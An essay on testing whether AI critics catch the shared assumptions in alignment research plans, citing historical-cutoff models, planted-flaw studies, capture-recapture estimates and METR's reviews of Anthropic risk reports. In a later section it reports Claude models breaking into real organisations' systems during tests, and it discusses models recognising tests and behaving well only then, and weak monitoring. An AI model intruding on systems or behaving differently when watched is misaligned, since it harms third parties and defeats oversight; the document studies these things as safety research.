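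### The physics model

GPT-1900 comes closest to the experiment a tester would want. Hla gave it further training on physics texts, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The model has to explain why the physics it learned cannot account for them. The observations include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and black-body radiation, the light a hot object gives off, both of which helped lead to quantum theory. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, reports that this version scored 0.58 on his physics test and that a later one did better.

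That score is weak evidence that a model can notice a false premise unprompted, because the question already reveals that something is wrong with the model's physics. A critic of a research plan has to work out which observation to worry about. If the reward favoured answers that resemble modern physics, training would also have taught the model where to look for the error.

Later text may also have leaked into the training data. This version descends from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. According to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model of that size includes some text from after 1900. Max Planck published his account of black-body radiation at the end of 1900, and Albert Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905, so even a little later text could contain the answers. Hla also trained a series of models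 on pre-1900 text only, which would make a better test.

### Why failure is hard to interpret

These models are small, and weak even for their size. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scores 51.6% on the science questions, where GPT-1900 does no better than chance. Old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old documents was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same documents, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If such a model fails to question the physics of 1900, it may be because it can't follow the argument.

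Talkie's developers also trained a modern twin that is useful as a control, with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web text. A tester could give both models the same dispute from 1930. If neither model can state the false premise, even though the twin's training text covers the outcome, the task is too hard for models of this kind. If only the twin succeeds, training on text about the outcome probably made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the twin's text was cleaner and covered different subjects, and Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

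Success would be more informative. If a weak model questioned a premise that nearly all its training text took for granted, and no later text had leaked into its training data, that would show that a model can question what it has read. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion words and word fragments of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing that model would be fairer, though it would still be far less capable than today's critics.

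Another way to rule out recall is to invent the science. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asks current models to work out an unfamiliar physics, make predictions with it and review the results. Because the physics is invented, testers can use the strongest models. But the test measures whether a model can reason within a new framework it is given, and doesn't show whether the model can notice that it is already working within an old one, as a critic must.

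### Alignment results published after the cutoff

Alignment is too young to have many famous reversals, and a model trained on text up to 1930 could not understand them anyway. A test closer to alignment research uses the period since a current model's training text ends. The tester looks for an alignment result from that period that contradicted researchers' expectations, gives the model a research plan written before the result, and checks whether the model names the premise that the result undermined.

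One candidate is OpenAI's March 2026 finding that the benefit of Tice and colleagues' good examples mostly faded after reasoning training. If a critic whose training text ended before then is given a plan to add such examples to pretraining, it should list among the plan's premises that the benefit survives reasoning training.

This test uses strong critics on the right subject, but it mostly covers premises that researchers would admit. For example, most alignment researchers would have agreed in 2025 that later training might undo an earlier effect. Researchers take longer to abandon a shared assumption, and by the time they do, the newest models have been trained on text about the change. Older models avoid this problem but are weaker. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, the largest of which has 4 billion parameters. *SciTBERT*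 (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) describes models trained on scientific text and patents with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025, but these only convert documents into numbers for comparison and can't write a critique.

A model's real training cutoff can also differ from the one its developer states, and researchers often discuss a result online before they publish it. Web search has to be off.

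Scoring is another problem, because "this may not generalise" would seem to predict almost any disappointing result. One safeguard is to write a false result for each plan that is equally disappointing but for a different reason. Someone who doesn't know which result is real then judges which one the critic's objection predicts, and a vague objection will fit both.

### Planted assumptions

A tester can avoid waiting for a reversal by writing plans that each depend on one hidden premise. Some premises should be common in alignment, such as that honesty is a stable property, and others uncommon, such as that people will ask their uncheckable questions in the same language as the training questions. The tester then compares how often the critic finds each kind. A critic passes if it finds both at high rates. One that finds 70% of the uncommon premises and 20% of the common ones can evidently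 find hidden premises, but is much worse at finding those the field habitually overlooks.

The comparison works only if the two kinds of premises are equally hard to find for someone without the field's frame. To check this, the tester could first give the plans to reviewers from outside the field and keep the pairs of premises that they find about equally often.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) come nearest to this design in *Tampered ML*. They wanted to know whether models could help automate alignment research, but built their test from highly rated machine learning papers. They reconstructed an experiment proposal from each paper, then made a second version with one flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder version, and got credit only if it was correct with the versions in both orders. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared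 with 25% for guessing. The pairs were harder than average because they had removed many that were easy for other models.

A researcher with a single plan has no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 rated each proposal separately, it gave the sound version the higher score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the mistakes are ones we would expect from a critic that has absorbed a field's habits. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes treated common practice as evidence that a design was sound. In one example, a model chose the flawed version because it followed the usual practice in visual reinforcement learning, and criticised the original for being less standard. The study did not vary how conventional the flaws were, so it can't show how much more often models miss a conventional flaw than an unusual one.

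The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Two of the models did considerably better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A test that tells the critic there is a hidden premise will therefore overstate what the critic finds in ordinary use.

The wording of the plan can also reveal the premise. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. The method compares changes in places that adopted the policy with changes in places that didn't, and assumes that without the policy, both would have followed the same trend. The researchers first planted flaws by adding sentences that named them, and their system detected every one. They then rewrote sections to describe a flawed study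 in ordinary prose, or deleted the evidence for an assumption. A program that searched for keywords caught 18% of these flaws, and their language model system caught 73%.

The test also has to include sound plans. Claude Opus 4.8 detected all 22 of the flaws that Zhang and colleagues wrote into a larger set of studies, but in 18 of the 22 cases it also objected to the same point in the sound version. Its perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it could tell a bad study from a good one. These studies were short and artificial, and models may behave differently on real ones.

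People may not agree that a premise planted in an alignment plan is a flaw. Human reviewers accepted an estimated 86% of the flaws in *Tampered ML*. When they didn't accept a flaw, they mostly thought the altered design was a legitimate alternative or that the harm depended on details the proposal left out. People would probably disagree more often about whether honesty is a stable property. The tester can reduce this disagreement by asking only whether the plan depends on the premise, not whether it is false.

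The most serious limitation, which checklists share, is that testers can plant only premises they have noticed. Zhang and colleagues write that their method "inherits the taxonomy's blind spots". Asking psychologists or auditors to suggest premises would help, although they have blind spots of their own.

A test of this kind also needs many different plans, because repeated runs on one plan add little. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model checked each of 24 medical prediction models three times for a planted flaw and found it in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs always agreed, so the study had 24 independent results rather than 72, and all three failures involved the same flaw. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, two apparently significant differences disappeared once the analysis grouped results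 from the same case. A hundred runs on each of ten plans would measure the critic's performance on those plans very precisely but would show very little about its general blind spots.

### Reworded plans

Restating a plan outside the field's vocabulary can test a critic as well as help it. The tester repeatedly gives the critic the example plan, first in its usual wording and then in the version about expense claims, and counts how often the critic asks whether honesty carries over to cases that nobody checks. If the rate is 5% for the first version and 50% for the second, the critic has the knowledge it needs but seldom applies it to a plan that sounds like alignment research. This test distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it more clearly than the other tests do.

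Rewording changes more than the frame, though. Luo and colleagues took everyday questions about activities such as cooking and fishing and had Claude rewrite them in the style of the 1800s at the same level of difficulty. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B did worse because it was less familiar with the prose, not because it had a blind spot about the activities.

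To separate the two effects, the tester can include an uncommon premise in each plan and reword both. The figures here are invented.

| Premise | Found in alignment wording | Found in everyday wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the field | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| Uncommon in the field | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

Rewording made the plan easier to criticise in general, which accounts for about 10 points. The other 25 are a reasonable estimate of how much the field's vocabulary was hiding. This estimate uses the economists' method again and has the same weakness. It assumes that easier prose would have helped both premises equally.

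The person rewording the plan usually knows which premise is at issue and may expose it by accident. For example, writing that a firm "trusts the rest because the audited ones were honest" nearly states the assumption. It is safer to give the rewording to someone who doesn't know what the test is about. A critic can also score the same on the original and reworded plans by missing the premise in both, so equal detection rates count as a pass only if they are high.

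### Comparison with human outsiders

The most direct way to discover what a critic overlooks is to give the same plan to people outside the field and see which problems they list that the critic missed. The tester should have alignment researchers list problems too. If the critic's list mostly matches the researchers' and has little in common with the outsiders', the critic probably shares the researchers' frame, although it may just share their technical knowledge.

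Two lists can also give an estimate of how many assumptions both groups missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reviewing the subject in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use in software inspection to 1992. Engineers there want to know how many faults remain after several people have read a document. For assumptions, the formula is

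estimated total = (found by models × found by people) / found by both

Suppose the models find 12 assumptions, the people find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The people found half of the models' 12, so they presumably found half of all the assumptions, and the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the two groups found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different assumptions, which leaves about 4 that neither group found.

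The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. If the two lists shared 5 assumptions, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 unfound, but if they shared 7, it would be about 17, with 2 unfound. Assumptions also don't carry marks as the fish do, so somebody has to decide whether "honesty generalises" and "the model has a stable character" are the same one. Mistaken objections tend to raise the estimate, because they usually appear on only one list.

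### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that the assumptions one group finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other group. Suppose the plan really has 30 assumptions, and neither group can see 10 of them because everyone involved takes them for granted. The models and the people search the other 20 and find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The counts and the estimate are the same as before, so nobody could tell from the two lists that 14 assumptions remain unfound instead of 4.

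The estimate is also too low if the blind spots are only partial. Of 30 assumptions, let 10 be easy and 20 hard. The models find 8 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, and the people find 7 and 3. If the groups search independently within each kind, they will have about 6 in common, and the formula gives about 19. In general, if a is the chance that the models find a given assumption and b the chance that the people do, then roughly

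estimate = true total × (average a × average b) / (average a × average b + covariance of a and b)

The covariance is positive when both groups tend to find the same things and negative when each tends to find what the other misses. A negative covariance makes the estimate too high. If an outsider's list shared only one item with the models' list, the formula would give a total of 120, which would mainly reflect that the two were looking for different things. The estimate would be useless, but so little overlap is an excellent result when the goal is to find assumptions.

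Software engineers have seen the underestimate in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. They improved it with a correction based on experience, which would be difficult to copy in alignment because nobody has past plans with a known number of assumptions. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) compared several versions of the method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. They found that with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the underestimate was substantial. Comparing one list from models with one from people is equivalent to using only two inspectors.

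Running one critic many times doesn't solve the problem. A related formula estimates the number of items still unseen as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If eight assumptions appear in one run each and four appear in two, about 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach on language model samples and warns that it tends to underestimate. The formula also covers only items that the same sampling process could still produce, so it leaves out any assumption the critic would never raise.

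*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a rare view of what such estimates leave out, because it had eleven models review mathematical papers with a reference list of 717 known problems. All eleven missed the same 72 problems. The papers' prose contained 131 claims that were stronger than the results justified, and the average model found 35% of these. If the models' misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed about one of these claims, but they all missed the same 21. Most of the 72 problems were minor, but the only serious one was also a claim in the prose.

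## Weighing the critic's objections and its silence

After running a critic on a plan, a researcher must sort through its objections, most of which will probably be false alarms. The researcher must also decide how much reassurance to take from the lack of objections to the rest of the plan.

### Sorting the objections

To sort the objections, researchers first check whether the plan contains the premise being criticized. If the premise is stated, the critic should be able to quote it. If it is unwritten, researchers can use the RAND planners' method and look for passages that rely on it. Suppose a critic objects that the example plan assumes the model wants to be honest. The plan depends on the model's answers to uncheckable questions being true, whatever the reason, so the objection fails as worded. A similar objection, that the model may be truthful only when somebody can check its answers,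 succeeds. Because critics sometimes point to the right passage for the wrong reason, researchers should briefly try to repair an objection before dropping it.

The researcher then checks whether the plan would fail if the premise were false. A critic might object that the plan assumes enough people will be available to mark answers. If too few are available, the project takes longer but its logic still holds. The plan also assumes that truthfulness does not depend on whether somebody can check. If that assumption is false, the plan's last step fails.

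The last check is to ask what observation would show that the premise is false. For the example plan, it could be a model that answers correctly when the prompt mentions an expert who will check the answer, and incorrectly when it doesn't. If nobody can think of such an observation, the objection may be empty, but it may also concern a concept that the field has never defined well, so it belongs on a separate list rather than being discarded.

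An objection that passes all three checks shows that the plan depends on a testable premise, but not that the premise is false.

### What the sorting costs

Suppose the critic raises 40 objections and each takes five minutes to check. The researcher spends 200 minutes. If one in five is sound, the list contains eight sound objections, at a cost of 25 minutes each. In general,

minutes per sound objection = minutes per check / share of objections that are sound

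so a critic that is right one time in 20 costs 100 minutes per sound objection.

Whether reading the critic's whole list of objections is worth the time depends on how much time a sound objection could save. Suppose a project will take 1,000 hours, and an objection that exposes a fatal premise at the start would save half of them. Reading the list is then worthwhile if the chance that it contains such an objection is greater than 1 in 150. For a one-week experiment, where such an objection would save 20 hours, the chance has to exceed 1 in 6.

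A reader may lose patience well before the stopping point given by this calculation. The first ten objections are all false alarms about 11% of the time when one in five is sound, and about 60% of the time when one in 20 is. A reader who has found nothing useful in ten tries may assume the rest are no better. RoastMyPost's users soon complained about its false alarms.

If a one-minute check of whether each objection's premise is in the plan removes 20 false alarms from the 40 objections, the total time falls to 120 minutes, or 15 per sound objection. Adding critics increases the time unless somebody merges the duplicates, since five critics with 40 objections each would take nearly 17 hours.

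### How people respond to machine criticism

People do act on a model's criticism of their writing. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised study of 20,000 reviews for the ICLR conference, in which feedback from a language model made the reviews clearer and easier to act on. Judgements seem harder to change. Few committee members in the AAAI-26 survey said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, perhaps partly because they dismissed the reviews.

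The opposite risk is relying on the critic too much. Li and colleagues simulated a process in which low-scoring papers were revised after each machine review and resubmitted, for up to six rounds. Human judges and the model both rated the revised papers as better. But the model kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed matters such as risk and fairness, which the human judges considered valuable. An author who revised a plan until this model scored it highly might cut its most candid passages. The simulation mainly used DeepSeek models from 2025, and newer critics may not have the same bias. Still, it seems safer to act on a critic's reasons and ignore its score.

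Dismissing an objection does the most harm when it concerns a shared assumption, and an insider sorting the list can easily mistake such an objection for a misunderstanding. One safeguard is to write a short reason beside each discarded objection. "The plan doesn't rely on this" is a good reason, but "Everybody knows this is true" is a bad one because insiders would say the same about any shared assumption.

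### What silence is worth

A critic can raise 40 objections about labels, baselines and sample sizes without mentioning the field's shared assumptions. Such a long list may make the review look thorough. There may have been no false assumption to find, but the critic may also have missed one or left it out through sycophancy.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of this silence:

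chance after silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the chance, before the review, that the plan rests on a false shared assumption. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the critic challenges such an assumption if there is one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it challenges a shared assumption when none is false.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 plans rest on a false shared assumption, and a critic has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The critic will be silent about 665 of the 700 good plans. If it detects 10% of the false assumptions, it will also be silent about 270 of the 300 bad plans. A plan it is silent about then has a 270/935, or 29%, chance of being bad, barely less than the original 30%. If it detects 70%, it will be silent about only 90 bad plans, and the chance falls to 90/755, or 12%. The table also shows the chance that a plan is bad when the critic objects,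 and includes a critic with more false alarms.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after silence | Chance after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29% | 46% |
| 70% | 5% | 12% | 86% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 50% |

Silence from the first critic is almost no evidence that an assumption is sound, but an objection raises the chance that the assumption is wrong from 30% to 46%. A critic that rarely flags shared assumptions can therefore still be useful when it does. False alarms weaken the evidence from the critic's objections more than the evidence from its silence.

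A critic's silence is strongly reassuring only if the critic is very good at detecting false assumptions. For silence to lower the chance that a shared assumption is false from 30% to 5%, the critic would have to detect about 88% of false shared assumptions. If it flags false assumptions no more often than true ones, its silence provides no reassurance.

The detection rate also has to be measured, and a small test leaves it very uncertain. If a tester plants ten assumptions and the critic finds seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Silence would then lower the chance to 23% if the rate is at the bottom of that range, or 3% if it is at the top. Somebody has already noticed the assumptions that get planted, so the critic's detection rate is probably lower for the others. Until somebody has measured the rate on similar plans, a researcher should assume that silence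 leaves the chance about the same.

The insider who sorts the critic's list also affects how much weight silence deserves. If the critic challenges 70% of false shared assumptions but the insider keeps only 30% of those challenges, the whole process detects 21% of the false assumptions. With the same false-alarm rate, silence then lowers the chance that an assumption is false only to 26%.

The formula also applies to a panel of critics. Suppose three critics each detect 40%. If they are independent, silence from all three lowers the chance to about 10%. If they always respond alike, their silence lowers it only to 21%, the same as silence from one.

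### A search that missed an incident

In 2026, Anthropic had to correct the reassuring impression left by a silence of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, the company disclosed three incidents, found by AI agents that searched roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in them.

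Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a loose check on the search's detection rate. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also happened in tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

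### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR also reviews developers' arguments about risk. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is a nonprofit that relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its review of an Anthropic report in October 2026 is a good case for comparing an outside human reviewer with a model.

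Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report makes its argument as a series of claims, much like a safety case. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company.

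For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions.

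Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

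A model given only the public text could not have made the point about monitoring, because the text left out the evidence. It could have produced useful questions about what Anthropic had withheld and how the conclusion would change if the missing examples were bad, but these would be much weaker than a critique based on the evidence itself.

A model could have made the point about detection. It is the same argument as the one about silence, because a test that finds no misalignment is reassuring only if it would have detected misalignment had there been any. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had also raised the problem publicly in March, in a review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Since the objection was already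 public, a model that raised it in August would have shown competence but not much independence.

A model could also have removed claims one at a time to test which ones the conclusion depends on. Judging by its headings, the *Risk Report* uses four lines of evidence to support the claim that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", though each alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion requires the four to be fairly independent, and a critic could ask whether they are. If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the assessment of the new models and the experience with earlier ones could mislead in the same way. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, so anyone can compare Claude's points with METR's.

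In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The reviewers objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. The argument therefore depended on an unstated premise, which a careful model could have identified from the text. The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, which would have been hard to catch from the summary alone.

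METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because new evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Researchers should treat a critic's objections the same way, because an objection can show that an argument fails even when its conclusion is true.

Reviewers with more access can examine more than the written argument. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers can also question staff. During one earlier review, follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A language model critic can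 write such questions too, but it needs someone to answer them.

### Outside the company but inside the field

METR is not part of Anthropic, but it belongs to the same field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes AI safety as a "small world" in which many premises remain hotly contested. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it depends on those companies for access. One co-author of its November research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw.

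Rules of this kind deal with incentives, so they can stop a reviewer from going easy on a future employer, but they can't make the reviewer doubt something both organisations believe. METR and Anthropic usefully disagreed about how strong the evidence was, but they broadly agreed about what kind of danger to look for and what kind of test would reveal it.

Shared assumptions could make METR and Anthropic too worried as easily as too relaxed. Mother Jones reports that some critics take AI's risks seriously but doubt that AI will improve itself in a runaway process, partly because recent progress has depended on huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. A reviewer with that view might challenge premises that neither organization would think to list.

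In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a related case for involving more scientists from outside the companies, who would come from a different milieu and have different incentives. To take part, they need to see the evidence and not just an evaluator's verdict. Publishing it would also let them judge the evaluators, and would help automated critics, which can't check evidence they haven't been given.

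### Dividing the work

Outside reviewers should read the plan in everyday language before they see any machine criticism. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may repeat each other's mistakes, investigate the same areas and share blind spots. Giving the assessment to only one of them may work better than giving it to both or to neither. Even if it is withheld until the reviews are finished, reviewers who know in advance what it will check may look elsewhere. That could be useful if the critic does those checks well, but an outsider who believes the critic is handling the assumptions may stop looking for them, so the organiser should explicitly ask outsiders to identify assumptions.

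Models should do most of the searching. They can check stated premises, list the ones the author would admit, and repeat the work on several wordings of the plan with little effort. They can also suggest which disciplines to recruit outsiders from.

Insiders are best able to sort the objections and design experiments, because they know what the plan relies on and which observations are feasible. But they should not have the final say on objections they reject as obviously wrong. An outsider who spends three minutes on each can review ten of these in half an hour. For the example plan, a psychologist might reinstate the objection about honesty and point to a study that suggests how to test it.

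One outside reviewer may not be enough. The psychologist can't tell whether a company's monitoring works, and an evaluator with access to the monitoring data may never question whether honesty is a single property. A plan that depends on unpublished evidence needs both kinds of reviewer.

An organisation that reviews many plans can also test how it shares a critic's output with reviewers. Gans suggests that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI assessment, then compare how much the reviewers disagree under each policy. A laboratory could do the same with its critic's list without knowing which plans were sound.
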